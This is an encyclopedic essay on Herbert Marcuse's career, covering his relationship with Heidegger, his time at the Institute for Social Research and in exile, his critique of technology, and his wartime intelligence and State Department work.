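# Herbert Marcuse: his career from Heidegger's student to critic of technology

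## Marcuse's early years, exile and academic posts

Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979) was a German-American philosopher and social critic who tried to combine Marx's account of capitalism first with Martin Heidegger's philosophy and later with Freud's psychology. He belonged to the Frankfurt School, the later name for the thinkers around the Institute for Social Research, who included Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. Horkheimer and Adorno returned to Germany after the Second World War, but Marcuse stayed in the United States. His books *Eros and Civilization* (1955) and *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) had readers in the New Left, the student, anti-war and civil rights radicals of the 1960s who had broken with both Soviet communism and the older labour parties. Journalists called him the movement's "father" or "guru", titles he rejected. Although he was a Jewish Marxist and a critic of American capitalism,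 he chose to study with Heidegger, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and he spent nine years working for the American government, some of them in an intelligence agency. He was nearly seventy when students in several countries took up his ideas. Admirers and opponents have drawn very different conclusions from these facts.

### War, revolution and the book trade

Marcuse grew up in Berlin in a prosperous, assimilated Jewish family. The army called him up in 1916, the year he left school. In a 1978 interview quoted in *Marcuse y Heidegger* (Jansen, 2019), he gave his family only a little credit for his upbringing and his school none. He said history had brought him up, meaning the war and the failed German revolution of 1918–19.

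That revolution began in November 1918, when soldiers and workers across Germany elected councils that competed for power with the new republican government. Marcuse sat on the soldiers' council of Reinickendorf, a district of Berlin. In a conversation with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in the late 1970s, he said he left the council very quickly, once the men began electing former officers to it. *Teoria e política* (Marcuse, Habermas and colleagues, 2019) gives the conversation in Portuguese translation. Marcuse also belonged briefly to the Social Democratic Party (SPD), which led the government. In January 1919 government troops murdered Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht, who had helped to found the German Communist Party about two weeks earlier. Marcuse held the SPD partly responsible and resigned, but he did not join the Communists because their factional fighting put him off. Accounts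 agree that he left the SPD but differ on when he joined. *The Dialectical Imagination* (Jay, 1973), the standard history of the Institute's first decades, dates his entry to 1917, whereas Marcuse himself spoke of joining after his time on the council.

He then studied for four semesters in Berlin and moved in 1920 to the University of Freiburg, where he studied mainly German literature, along with philosophy and economics. His doctoral thesis of 1922, *Der deutsche Künstlerroman*, dealt with German novels whose hero is an artist. Marcuse started from Hegel's aesthetics and two early books by the Hungarian critic Georg Lukács, *Soul and Form* and *The Theory of the Novel*. He argued that an epic poem presents the shared life of a people, while a novel presents longing and striving because its hero no longer feels at home in any such shared life. The artist feels this most sharply because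 he can imagine an ideal life but has to live in a society that falls far short of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Marcuse* treats this gap between ideal and real as the start of a concern that continues through his last book, *The Aesthetic Dimension* (1978).

Heidegger did not supervise this doctorate, although biographical summaries often name him as the supervisor. He taught at Freiburg between 1919 and 1923 only as a *Privatdozent*, an unsalaried lecturer of the lowest academic rank in Germany, and the right to sponsor doctoral students began at the next rank. The thesis was on literature, and the curriculum vitae at the end of it mentions neither Heidegger nor Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology and Freiburg's best-known philosopher. Marcuse had certainly heard Heidegger lecture. In a letter of May 1929 he remembered a shy and obstinate man who, eight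 years before, had looked out of the window of a small lecture room as he talked. The confusion probably comes from Marcuse's second thesis, on Hegel, which he did write for Heidegger.

After his doctorate, Marcuse returned to Berlin, and his father bought him a share in S. Martin Fraenkel's small publishing house and antiquarian bookshop. Peter-Erwin Jansen, the German editor of his papers, recounts this in the foreword to a volume of posthumous writings, Marcuse (2009), *Ökologie und Gesellschaftskritik*. Marcuse compiled catalogues and bibliographies, including one of Schiller that appeared in 1925. He also ran a sort of left-wing salon, where people discussed Marxist theory, Gestalt psychology and abstract painting. By then he had read Lukács's *History and Class Consciousness*, and he thought he had read Karl Korsch's *Marxism and Philosophy* too. These are the founding texts of what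 scholars now call Western Marxism, the Marxist thought that developed outside the Soviet tradition and often against it. Marcuse told Habermas that both authors treated Marxism as more than a party strategy. He had read Lukács before he came to Heidegger, which matters for the later argument about his intellectual debts.

Marcuse read Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) with a friend in Berlin and decided to return to Freiburg to work with Heidegger. Most accounts date the move to 1928, but Jay and the family's website, the *Herbert Marcuse Official Homepage*, give 1929. Jansen (2009), in *Etablierung im Exil*, dates the family's move to 1928 and a son's birth to that November. The family may therefore have moved at the very end of the year, which would explain the disagreement.

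### The habilitation, the Institute and critical theory

In Freiburg, Marcuse wanted to earn a habilitation, the second German academic qualification, without which a scholar could not hope for a chair. Felix Weil, the Institute's founder, described the procedure to Jay as it stood around 1920. The candidate wrote a further thesis, found two full professors to sponsor it, and defended it before all the full professors of the department. If he passed, they permitted him to lecture in one field as a *Privatdozent*, with no salary and only a share of his students' fees. Marcuse finished his thesis in 1930 and published it in 1932 as *Hegel's Ontology and the Theory of Historicity*, but he never obtained the qualification.

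The Institute for Social Research offered another way to work as a scholar. Weil, the son of a grain merchant who had made his fortune in Argentina, persuaded his father to endow a Marxist research institute in Frankfurt with 120,000 marks a year, when an unmarried assistant could live on 200 marks a month. The founders dropped the name "Institute for Marxism" as too provocative. The Prussian education ministry approved the Institute on 3 February 1923. It had ties to the university but was funded independently. Its constitution gave the director, who had to hold a university chair, nearly complete control. Carl Grünberg, the first director to take office, favoured the history of the labour movement. Horkheimer, who succeeded him in 1930, wanted to take the Institute in a different direction.

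In his inaugural address of January 1931, Horkheimer asked how a society's economic life, its members' psychological development and changes in its culture are connected. He wanted philosophers to pose such questions and economists, psychologists and sociologists to study them empirically, each side correcting the other. This programme led to critical theory, which studies a society to show what domination it contains and how it could be freer. Its purpose was practical from the beginning. In his September 1933 foreword to the Institute's journal, the *Zeitschrift für Sozialforschung*, Horkheimer described his colleagues as seeing theory as a factor in improving reality (Horkheimer, 1933, *Vorwort*).

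The fullest early statements of critical theory date from 1937, when Horkheimer published "Traditional and Critical Theory" and Marcuse a companion essay, "Philosophy and Critical Theory". Marcuse argued that words like reason, freedom and truth have a real content, even though the philosophers who used them had accepted an unfree society. The critical theorist therefore keeps these concepts and uses them to criticize that society. Marcuse thought that answering Kant's question of what man is required showing what people could become under the conditions already available, and which social arrangements prevented it, rather than just describing people as they happen to be.

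The approach also had a more personal use for Marcuse. He told Habermas that everyone at the Institute felt bound to explain fascism from Marxist theory itself, without ad hoc additions. Freud seemed to supply a missing layer of explanation, a reason why the extraordinary revolutionary chance of 1918–19 had been wasted. Marcuse had read some Freud before, but he began studying him systematically only at the Institute.

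### How the Institute hired him

The correspondence that Jansen studied in the Marcuse archive shows that Kurt Riezler, the chief administrator of Frankfurt University, mattered most in Marcuse's joining the Institute. It also shows a slower process than the usual short account, which consists of an interview, a letter of support from Husserl and a recommendation from Leo Löwenthal, the sociologist of literature who edited the Institute's journal from day to day.

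Marcuse first wrote to Riezler in 1931 to ask about a subsidy for printing his Hegel book. Riezler passed the request to Albert Einstein, who sat on a foundation's committee. By October Marcuse was asking about a habilitation in Frankfurt. Riezler promised to try, but in July 1932 he reported that the prospects were very poor. On 8 November he reported that he had spoken with Horkheimer, who was willing to see Marcuse, and that there was a possible fellowship for work that had little to do with "speculative philosophy". Horkheimer had shown little enthusiasm the year before for a pupil of Heidegger's. Löwenthal conducted the interview in Horkheimer's place, meeting Marcuse in Frankfurt in late 1932, and acted as go-between.

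Husserl's part in bringing Marcuse to the Institute is the least certain. Jay writes that Husserl asked Riezler to intercede, and Löwenthal had the same impression when Jansen wrote to him about it in 1989. In the one letter from Husserl to Marcuse that Jansen quotes, from January 1932, Husserl only thanks him for the Hegel book and praises its care. When Habermas asked Marcuse how he had come to the Institute, Marcuse said it was "by chance", through Riezler, and that he could no longer remember how they had met. He did not mention Husserl. Husserl may well have interceded, but the surviving letters document Riezler's efforts and not his.

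Marcuse knew little of his new colleagues beyond the first volume of their journal. The political situation drew him to the Institute. By the end of 1932 he was sure that he could never qualify under a Nazi government, and he knew that the Institute had prepared to emigrate. He officially joined on 29 or 30 January 1933 (Jansen has given both dates in different publications). Hitler became chancellor on the 30th.

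### Geneva, Paris and New York

Marcuse never worked in Frankfurt because the Institute was already leaving when he joined. Horkheimer's colleagues had opened a branch in Geneva in 1931 and quietly moved most of the endowment to the Netherlands. They sent Marcuse straight to Geneva. The German authorities closed the Frankfurt building and seized the library in the spring of 1933, and the Gestapo dissolved the Institute by decree in July.

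Sources disagree about when Marcuse left Germany, partly because they are dating different events. Martin Jay writes in his introduction to Jansen (2021), *Über Herbert den Greisen und Leo den Weisen*, that Marcuse left Freiburg in December 1932. Heidegger wished him well for his work in Geneva in a letter of 4 January 1933, so the plan was settled by then. The *Herbert Marcuse Official Homepage* gives 1933 for the emigration, which is consistent with his visa records. The Swiss issued him a visa on 23 June 1933, and the German consulate in Zurich later gave him one on condition that he officially leave Germany by 1 January 1934. The evidence therefore supports December 1932 for his departure from Freiburg and 1933 for his emigration, but it does not settle the day he crossed the border.

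In Geneva he contributed to the Institute's *Studies on Authority and Family*, alongside the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, though he later said that real collective work began only in New York. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then stayed briefly in Paris. The Institute had a small office there, and a Paris publisher had taken over its journal after the Leipzig firm grew afraid to print it. On 28 June 1934 Marcuse boarded the liner *Majestic* at Cherbourg, and he was in New York by 7 July. His wife and son followed later.

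Columbia University had given the Institute a house on 117th Street. Horkheimer would gather whoever was in, present a topic or a newspaper cutting and ask whether it deserved an article. A speech Hitler gave to industrialists in Düsseldorf prompted Marcuse's essay on the liberal and the totalitarian state. Manuscripts went to Löwenthal, then to Horkheimer, and were then discussed again. Marcuse insisted to Habermas that Horkheimer suggested subjects and did not dictate them, but he also called the organisation hierarchical and authoritarian, and said he was one of its marginal figures in the early days. Horkheimer strictly forbade ties with émigré political groups because he feared they would endanger the arrangement with Columbia.

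In 1935 Adorno, who would have liked Marcuse's Geneva post himself, complained to Horkheimer about his working with Marcuse, who Adorno said would have been a fascist if he had not been of Jewish origin. As evidence he cited the preface to Marcuse's book on Hegel, which thanked Heidegger. The letter was spiteful, and in a review three years earlier Adorno had found it promising that the same book was moving away from Heidegger. Horkheimer kept Marcuse on, assigned him the history of ideas from the Reformation onwards in the Institute's public lectures at Columbia, and had him write the programmatic essay of 1937.

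Marcuse's main work of these years was *Reason and Revolution* (1941), a study of Hegel and the social theory that followed him. Marcuse wrote it to reclaim Hegel from right-wing interpreters, and argued that Hegel's basic concepts were opposed to the tendencies that had led to fascism.

Marcuse left Columbia in May 1941, although some summaries place him there until 1942. He followed Horkheimer to California, hoping to work closely with him. But Adorno had become Horkheimer's chief partner, and the two wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* without Marcuse. The Institute was also short of money, and Marcuse found no other work in Los Angeles. In 1942 he went back east to take a government job that Franz Neumann, a lawyer and fellow member of the Institute, had found for him.

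### Posts from 1928 to 1979

| Years | Employer or institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1932 | University of Freiburg | Candidate for habilitation |
| 1933–1934 | Institute for Social Research, Geneva | Research member |
| 1934–1942 | Institute for Social Research, New York; California from May 1941 | Research member |
| 1942–1945 | Office of War Information, then Office of Strategic Services (OSS) | Analyst |
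| 1945–1951 | US State Department | Analyst |
| 1952–1954 | Columbia and Harvard | Researcher and teacher |
| 1954–1965 | Brandeis University | Professor |
| 1965–1970 | University of California, San Diego | Professor |
| 1970–1979 | None | Retired; writer and lecturer |

Sources disagree about some of these posts and dates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Marcuse Heidegger's assistant at Freiburg, but Jay writes that their relations soured before Heidegger could take him on, which fits better with Marcuse's leaving without any prospect of a job. The *Herbert Marcuse Official Homepage* dates his service in the OSS, the wartime intelligence agency, from 1942. However, he worked first for the Office of War Information, and biographers who separate the two agencies usually put his transfer in 1943. Jansen's 2021 volume says Marcuse accepted the San Diego chair in 1964, while his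 2009 essay dates the appointment to 1965, the year the family's site gives for the end of his time at Brandeis. Marcuse presumably accepted in 1964 and moved in 1965, which would reconcile the dates.

Three questions about Marcuse's career remain disputed. The first is how much his critique of technology owed to Heidegger. Jansen thinks readers have exaggerated Heidegger's influence and understated that of Lukács, Hegel and Marx. The second is how to interpret his government service, since he worked first against Nazi Germany and then, during the Cold War, for the State Department until 1951. The third is whether he led the New Left or only spoke for it.

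## Heidegger and the sources of Marcuse's critique of technology

### *Being and Time* and the 1928 essay

When *Being and Time* appeared in 1927, neo-Kantians and neo-Hegelians dominated philosophy in the German universities, and Marcuse found both schools remote from the life around him. Heidegger instead wrote about existence, death, care and the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without noticing. In an interview published as *Heidegger's Politics* (Olafson, 1977), Marcuse said that he and many of his generation had seen in Heidegger "a new beginning", the first radical attempt to give philosophy concrete foundations. Immanen (2022) argues in *Toward a Concrete Philosophy* that Adorno and Horkheimer took *Being and Time* seriously for much the same reason.

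Marcuse also had a Marxist's reason for reading it. Before the war, many Marxists had treated revolution as the outcome of economic laws. This left them unable to explain why it later succeeded in backward Russia and failed in the advanced countries. Lukács blamed reification, the process by which relations between people under capitalism come to look like relations between things, which nobody can alter. Heidegger contrasted an inauthentic life, absorbed in what "they" do and think, with an authentic one in which a person takes up possibilities of his own. In *Heidegger and Marcuse*, the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg explains that a Marxist could read this as a criticism of reification and a call to act. Feenberg adds that Heidegger understood his own theory in roughly this way in 1933, when he put it at the service of the Nazis.

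Marcuse tried to combine Heidegger and Marx in five essays, by Angus's count in *Herbert Marcuse's Heideggerian Marxism*, beginning with "Contributions to a Phenomenology of Historical Materialism" (1928). He started from historicity, Heidegger's term for the way human existence is shaped by its past and takes it over. Marcuse accepted this idea but objected that Heidegger wrote as if everyone lived in the same world. He argued that a wealthy capitalist lives in a different world from a small farmer or factory worker, and that they cannot understand each other on the things that matter most to their existence. He concluded that philosophers have to ask about the material conditions that make up a person's history, which he thought Heidegger had not even started to do.

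In Feenberg's reconstruction, labour is central to Marcuse's version of Heidegger's philosophy. People reach towards the future by transforming nature together, as members of classes. Alienated labour makes life inauthentic, and the authentic act is the revolutionary one that changes the conditions of labour.

In this essay Marcuse praised *Being and Time* as the point at which bourgeois philosophy "unmakes itself from the inside", but he thought the book had gone as far as such philosophy could go. Half a century later he told Olafson that he had had relatively few reservations about Heidegger between 1928 and 1932. Feenberg cites the remark as an example of how unreliable philosophers are about themselves, and a letter that Jansen quotes supports Feenberg's view. In May 1929 Marcuse wrote to Maximilian Beck, whose journal had printed the essay, about Heidegger's lectures to an audience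 of some 600. He found them too rhetorical, too preachy and too primitive, and he noticed a drift towards transcendental metaphysics that he thought most of the audience had missed.

Marx's *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts* of 1844 came out in 1932. Marcuse found in them the philosophical account of labour and alienation that he had been trying to build with Heidegger's help. He later said that after this, "Heidegger versus Marx" was no longer a problem for him.

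### The failed habilitation

Marcuse's second thesis presented Hegel as the first thinker to raise the problem of being and time, a provocative claim to make to Heidegger, who had written *Being and Time*. The cards and letters that Jansen found in the Marcuse archive document much of what followed.

On 17 April 1930 Heidegger answered a letter and asked Marcuse to come to his house one Tuesday evening. On 27 September he wrote that he had read Marcuse's whole manuscript at Todtnauberg, the Black Forest village where he had a hut. He called its approach very apt and said it was far enough along to publish as a preparatory study, though he disagreed with Marcuse on some essential points. He wanted to go over it again in Freiburg, where he had his edition of Hegel, and then discuss it in person. They may never have had that discussion. A meeting planned for late October apparently fell through,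 and on 14 December Heidegger proposed another date.

By early 1931 Marcuse was trying to get the book printed and needed a professor's report. In a letter of 27 March Heidegger advised him to apply to the *Notgemeinschaft*, a body that funded German research, and offered to write the report. He asked for a detailed synopsis because he had read the study six months earlier and no longer remembered its contents clearly. He added that he had been ill with influenza and that Marcuse would have to be patient. That autumn Marcuse turned to Riezler, hoping to qualify in Frankfurt instead. In his reply of 1 October, Riezler insisted that Marcuse tell only Heidegger about the plan.

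Scholars have given three accounts of what went wrong. According to the biographer Barry Katz, Marcuse said that as far as he knew Heidegger had never read the thesis. The September postcard contradicts this, and the disagreements Heidegger mentioned suggest that he really had read it. The request for a synopsis may explain why Marcuse thought he hadn't. Marcuse's memory of Heidegger was fallible in other ways. He told Olafson that Heidegger had spoken highly of Husserl "to the very end", yet in a letter to Marcuse of 4 January 1933, Heidegger counted Husserl among the fiercest opponents of existential philosophy.

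Seyla Benhabib, who translated the Hegel book into English, suggested that Marcuse may never have begun the formal procedure. She relied on his remark to Habermas that by 1932 he knew he could not qualify under a Nazi regime. Jansen disagrees, and 1932 is indeed too late to explain it, since Heidegger had the finished thesis by September 1930 and Marcuse was already looking to Frankfurt a year later. But Benhabib could still be right, because none of the documents Jansen quotes records an application to the faculty, a second sponsor or a defence. The only hint that the procedure had begun is a note Marcuse wrote on the back of the December postcard, asking a Mr A. Seidemann to return "the original". Jansen suspects that Seidemann handled the formalities and that Marcuse was withdrawing the thesis, but Marcuse could equally have meant the postcard itself.

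The third account is that Heidegger rejected the thesis. Benhabib reports that Marcuse seems to have told Habermas so, and Löwenthal wrote to Jansen in 1989 that he had always believed Heidegger stood in the way. Immanen (2018), in *Revisiting Marcuse's "Habilitation Odyssey" in the Light of Heidegger's "Black Notebooks"*, accepts that Heidegger rejected it and finds three plausible motives: philosophical objections, anti-Marxism and antisemitism. He relies on Heidegger's lectures on Hegel, the antisemitic passages in Heidegger's private notebooks, and the few recorded remarks Heidegger made about Marcuse, which are hostile to both Jews and Marxists. This evidence makes the motives credible, but it does not establish that Heidegger acted on them in 1930. Feenberg considers it unclear whether Heidegger rejected the thesis at all.

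The surviving correspondence is more consistent with evasion than with an open refusal. Heidegger read the thesis, praised it, put off talking about it and never sponsored it. Marcuse may well have called that a rejection, and the practical result was the same. By the end of 1932 Marcuse, "a Jew and a Marxist" in his own words (quoted by Crane in *Dämmerung Appendix I*), had no reason left to seek the qualification.

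### The break with Heidegger

Heidegger became rector of Freiburg University in 1933 and publicly supported Hitler. Marcuse said this came as a complete surprise, since nothing in Heidegger's lectures or seminars had hinted at it. He began to criticize Heidegger in writing almost at once. In a 1933 fragment, translated by Crane, he objected that Heidegger used death, the plainest sign that existence has no guaranteed meaning, to give existence its highest meaning. Heidegger then extended that meaning beyond the individual's death with ideas such as "heritage" and "community of fate". In a 1934 essay on the totalitarian state, Marcuse accused Heidegger and the jurist Carl Schmitt of devaluing reason and so leaving thought with no defence against power.

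Marcuse saw Heidegger again in 1947, at Todtnauberg in Germany. Heidegger told him that he had dissociated himself from the regime in 1934, had criticized it in his lectures and had been under Gestapo surveillance. Marcuse wrote to him on 28 August, in the first letter in *Tri pisma*, a Slovenian edition of their correspondence. He said he would not dispute this account, but that Heidegger had never publicly retracted what he had said in 1933 and 1934. Marcuse acknowledged that he and many others had learned an enormous amount from Heidegger, but he refused to separate the philosopher from the man because doing so contradicted Heidegger's own philosophy. He wrote that a philosopher can make a political mistake and admit it, but cannot be mistaken about a regime that killed millions of Jews merely because they were Jews.

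Heidegger replied in six points on 20 January 1948. He called a few sentences in his speeches as rector a lapse, and said that a public retraction would have meant death for him and his family. On the murder of the Jews, he added only that the same charge would apply to one of the Allies if Marcuse replaced "Jews" with "East Germans", a reference to the expulsion of Germans from the eastern territories. The only difference he allowed was that the whole world knew what had happened since 1945, whereas the Nazis had hidden their terror from the German people. He had already expressed a similar view privately in April 1946, when, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books, he ranked the expulsions above all earlier organized crimes.

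Marcuse hesitated for months before he answered on 13 May. With that sentence, he wrote, Heidegger had placed himself outside the *logos*, the realm in which people can still talk to each other. He asked how anyone could equate the torture and annihilation of millions with a forced resettlement in which, with a few possible exceptions, neither had happened. By Heidegger's reasoning, he argued, the Allies should have kept Auschwitz and Buchenwald running for East Germans and Nazis, and then the account would be settled. The Nazis had murdered several of Marcuse's relatives, including two aunts at Treblinka. Jansen (2022), in *Weises Schweigen?*, thinks he had probably read a cousin's 57-page account of the camps before he first wrote to Heidegger.

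The correspondence ended there. Shortly before *One-Dimensional Man* appeared, Marcuse told the Czech philosopher Karel Kosík that he would now reject any claim of an affinity between Heidegger and Marx, as *Marcuse's letter to Karel Kosik* records. Yet he quoted Heidegger on technology in that book.

### The 1941 essay on technology

Marcuse had first written about technology in "Some Social Implications of Modern Technology", which the Institute's journal printed in 1941. He distinguished technics, the machinery of industry, transport and communication, from technology, the whole social arrangement built around the machines. People can use technics to extend either freedom or oppression. Technology includes how people organize production, the habits of thought this encourages and the power some people gain over others.

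Marcuse's argument starts with the middle classes who fought against feudalism and absolute monarchy. They claimed that every individual had reason and rights, and could therefore judge any institution by rational standards. That idea suited an economy of many independent owners. As large corporations replaced them and the state became more involved in the economy, more and more people depended for a living on what he called the apparatus, the coordinated system of production and administration. Within it, the rational person is the one who most efficiently "accepts and executes what is allocated to him". People use their reason to adapt to the apparatus and lose the habit of asking whether its goals are good.

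Marcuse called this way of thinking technological rationality. Bureaucracy strengthened it, because an official's order looks like the requirement of an impartial system, which hides the power behind it. Frederick Taylor's methods, which timed and standardized each movement of a job, and Henry Ford's assembly line also strengthened it. Marcuse thought they reduced the worker's independence to "compliant efficiency".

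Marcuse saw two hopeful tendencies in the same development. As tasks become simpler and more alike, almost anyone can learn them, which makes a rigid hierarchy of experts harder to justify. Machines also reduce the labour needed to produce necessities, which could free people to develop themselves. This second point came from Marx. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of the 1850s, Marx argued that competition forces capitalists to keep replacing workers with machinery, until automation could make wage labour a minor part of most people's lives.

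Marcuse added a psychological side to the argument in *Eros and Civilization* (1955). Following Freud, he suggested that people work off some of their destructive impulses through technical mastery of nature, but that this does not tame them enough to make them harmless. Even so, he did not want to return to the crafts. He argued that mechanical work had so little to do with human abilities that society could hand it over to machines, which would end alienated labour by completing the separation between workers and their work.

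### What *One-Dimensional Man* added

By 1964 Marcuse was applying this analysis to the prosperous democracies of the West. He called them totalitarian, by which he meant that they coordinate people by manipulating their needs, without terror. A worker who wants the goods the system supplies has little reason to oppose it.

Automation connects the two sides of his theory. Mechanized production gives people less exhausting work and more to buy, and Marcuse thought it tied workers more closely to the firms that employed them. But full automation of necessary labour would free most of their time, and a society that disciplines its members through jobs could hardly stay the same after that. He wrote that advanced industrial society was well capable of releasing people's energy in this way into a "realm of freedom beyond necessity". He concluded that the opposite was happening in practice, because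 the owners and managers of industry had an interest in keeping people at work and in need.

The book's new philosophical claim was that modern scientists approach nature from the start as something to control and organize, a prior attitude Marcuse called the "technological a priori". For Aristotle, a thing's essence includes what it ought to become, and a craftsman helps to realize it. Modern scientists instead describe nature in quantities and leave purpose out. Marcuse accepted that their results are true. Their attitude does little harm in a laboratory, but in a capitalist economy it serves those who already treat both nature and people as material to be managed, and technology had become, in his words, "the great vehicle of reification".

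It followed that a free society would need a different science and technology, as well as new owners for the existing machines. In *An Essay on Liberation* (1969) he imagined technique taking on the character of art. Habermas had objected to this idea in 1968, in an essay written for Marcuse's seventieth birthday. Habermas argued that human beings survive by working on nature and that technology follows the logic of work in any society, so he could not see how they could replace "our" technology with a different kind.

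### Heidegger, Husserl or Marx

Feenberg reads the fifth and sixth chapters of *One-Dimensional Man* as an unstated reply to Heidegger's "The Question Concerning Technology". Heidegger had also contrasted Aristotle's idea of making with the modern attitude, and held that people see the world as raw material before they build the machines that exploit it. Feenberg's best evidence is an article Marcuse published in French in 1960 as a preview of the book, which credited Heidegger with the insight that the "project" of an instrumental world comes before any particular technology. Marcuse changed the idea by tying the project to human needs for peace and enjoyment that existing society represses. In *The Dialectic of Life* Feenberg maintains that "vestiges of Heidegger's ontology persist" in Marcuse to the end, long after he stops mentioning Heidegger.

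The historian John Abromeit's *Left Heideggerianism or Phenomenological Marxism?* (2010) gives Heidegger a much smaller part. Abromeit points out that technology had nothing to do with Marcuse's interest in Heidegger in the 1920s. He traces Marcuse's concept of technological rationality to a debate at the Institute around 1940 over whether capitalism was turning into a state-run system. The philosophy of science in *One-Dimensional Man* comes mainly from Husserl's last major work, *The Crisis of the European Sciences*, where Husserl argued that scientists forget how their abstractions grew out of everyday practice. Marcuse mentions Heidegger only in passing in *One-Dimensional Man*, and an essay he wrote on the same subject in 1965 discusses Husserl without mentioning Heidegger. Abromeit adds that Marcuse blamed technological society for subverting reason, whereas Heidegger called reason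 the most stubborn enemy of thought.

The dates support Abromeit on the core of the theory. Marcuse set out his account of efficiency, adaptation and release from labour in his 1941 essay, before Heidegger's later philosophy could have influenced it. Heidegger first gave "The Question Concerning Technology" as a lecture in 1953. Marcuse knew the analysis of tools in *Being and Time* well, but in 1941 he drew on Marx and on American writers about the machine such as Thorstein Veblen and Lewis Mumford. By Abromeit's count, *One-Dimensional Man* is the only major work Marcuse published after 1934 that refers to Heidegger explicitly.

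Feenberg's case is stronger for what Marcuse added in the 1960s. Marcuse quoted Heidegger's writings on technology in support of the technological a priori, and the 1960 article shows that he was thinking about Heidegger as he prepared the book. The parallel between whole chapters is also plausible, although Marcuse never said he intended it. Part of the disagreement is about how best to defend Marcuse today. Abromeit quotes Feenberg as conceding that Marcuse would have thought a return to phenomenology impossible, but arguing that it would have helped him.

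Marcuse stated his own objection most sharply in a 1977 interview with Olafson. He said that Heidegger treated technology as a force in itself, removed from the "power relations" that determine its use, and so turned it into fate. In the same answer, he admitted that he did not understand much of what Heidegger had written on the subject. Sokolsky-Tifft (2020), in *Heidegger and Marcuse: A history of disenchantment*, warns that hindsight colours this interview, and Marcuse said that he had recognized the repressive side of *Being and Time* only after 1933. But he had already taken the same position on technology in 1964, when he wrote, on the page after he introduced the technological a priori, that "the social mode of production, not technics is the basic historical factor". When Olafson asked what he still owed to Heidegger, Marcuse mentioned a certain kind of thinking and the rule that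 a reader must do justice to a text even while doing violence to it.

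## Government service and Soviet research, 1942 to the mid-1950s

### From the Institute to Washington

Marcuse went into government work reluctantly. The Institute's endowment had been shrinking since the late 1930s, and Horkheimer mainly wanted to keep enough of it to pay for his own scholarly work in the long term. Horkheimer had pushed Neumann towards the OSS because the Institute could no longer afford him, and in 1943 he did the same to Otto Kirchheimer, a legal scholar who worked for it part-time. Marcuse found it harder to leave, as Makin-Waite (2020) recounts in *The Frankfurt School against the Nazis*. He already had government job offers, and his wife, Sophie, wanted him to stop depending on the Institute, but he still begged Horkheimer to keep him on.

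In December 1942 Marcuse joined the intelligence bureau of the Office of War Information, the government's wartime propaganda agency, as a researcher and translator. He moved to the OSS the following spring, in March 1943 according to Makin-Waite, or in April according to *Under Surveillance*, Gennaro and Kellner's (2009) study of his FBI file. April is more likely, because an FBI report of 20 April 1943 says he was still at the Office of War Information and applying to the OSS.

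Marcuse worked in the Research and Analysis Branch of the OSS, where scholars wrote reports on enemy and occupied countries. The branch employed more than 1,200 people, about two-thirds of them in the United States. Neumann was deputy chief of its Central European Section, which had just over forty staff. Recruiters seem to have cared little about politics, although antisemitism and suspicion of radicals limited promotion. The Marxist economists Paul Sweezy and Paul Baran, later associated with the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, also served in the OSS. Neumann briefly passed classified material to Soviet intelligence.

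The analysts worked from German newspapers, intercepted telephone calls, recordings of Nazi broadcasts and notes from prisoner interrogations. Neumann concentrated on the German economy and society. According to Müller's *Bearing Witness to the Liquidation of Western Dasein*, Marcuse worked mainly as a critic of Nazi ideology.

### The reports on Nazi Germany

The branch circulated its reports unsigned. Raffaele Laudani, who edited *Secret Reports on Nazi Germany* (2013), compared the texts with other archival papers and the authors' recollections, and attributed nearly thirty of them wholly or mainly to Marcuse, Neumann and Kirchheimer. The three men toned down their philosophical vocabulary for official readers but kept their own theory of Nazism. Horkheimer and the Institute's economist, Friedrich Pollock, thought the pursuit of power was replacing the pursuit of profit in Germany. Neumann's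 group held that the Nazi economy was still capitalist and that large firms and cartels were profiting from it. Marcuse had shown some sympathy for both views. In a 1942 paper he described Germany as divided between industry, the party and the army, and wrote that the old bureaucracy and big business had to recognize "a new master".

This theory affected whom the Allies should punish. Roosevelt and Churchill had promised to destroy Prussian militarism. Marcuse and the historian Felix Gilbert replied in a short report that the Nazis had already broken the power of the Prussian landowners, and that the drive to war came from industry. Marcuse then compiled a list of 1,800 businessmen, industrialists and bankers who had helped the Nazis to take and hold power, many of them from companies and associations that looked independent of the party. His section wanted the army to arrest them along with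 the roughly 220,000 "active Nazis" it already planned to detain.

The American authorities largely ignored this advice. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, used the section's files as evidence of Nazi crimes but several times disregarded its recommendations on whom to put on trial. Neumann resigned as head of the war crimes research team a few days into the main trial. Many of the "economic war criminals" he had helped identify returned to important positions in West German business, and most of the judges who had enforced Nazi law kept their posts.

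Marcuse had more success with a proclamation dissolving the Nazi Party. He wrote an early draft in the summer of 1944, and the Allies based the version they issued in May 1945 on it. He also opposed plans to turn Germany back into a farming country. The Allies eventually dropped these plans, but it is hard to attribute this to his reports. The historian Petra Marquardt-Bigman, whose findings Müller summarizes, showed that the War and State Departments made heavy use of the branch's information, but she could not firmly connect its suggestions to any decision by senior policy makers, who read only summaries.

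The analysts also disagreed about antisemitism. In 1943 Neumann persuaded the OSS to adopt his "spearhead" theory. He argued that the Nazis would go on to turn the methods of terror they were using on Jews against Poles, Czechs, Catholics, socialists and eventually anyone who stood in their way, and that their final aim was to destroy all free institutions. Leo Löwenthal, who was then working on antisemitism with Horkheimer and Adorno, wrote to Marcuse and convinced him that this theory had serious flaws. Löwenthal saw the Jews instead as a "scapegoat", whom the regime blamed to divert popular anger from itself. By the end of the war Marcuse and Neumann had both come to think that antisemitism increasingly forced Germans either to identify with the regime or to suffer for dissenting. All three explanations treat the persecution as a means to something else, so they don't easily explain why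 the Nazis went on killing Jews when doing so no longer served any other purpose.

### The State Department

President Truman closed the OSS on 1 October 1945 and transferred its Research and Analysis Branch to the State Department. Marcuse went with it and became chief of the Central European Branch in the department's Division of Research for Europe. By the spring of 1946, critics were accusing the new research office of communist tendencies. Marcuse stayed on partly because Sophie had cancer and he did not feel free to leave Washington.

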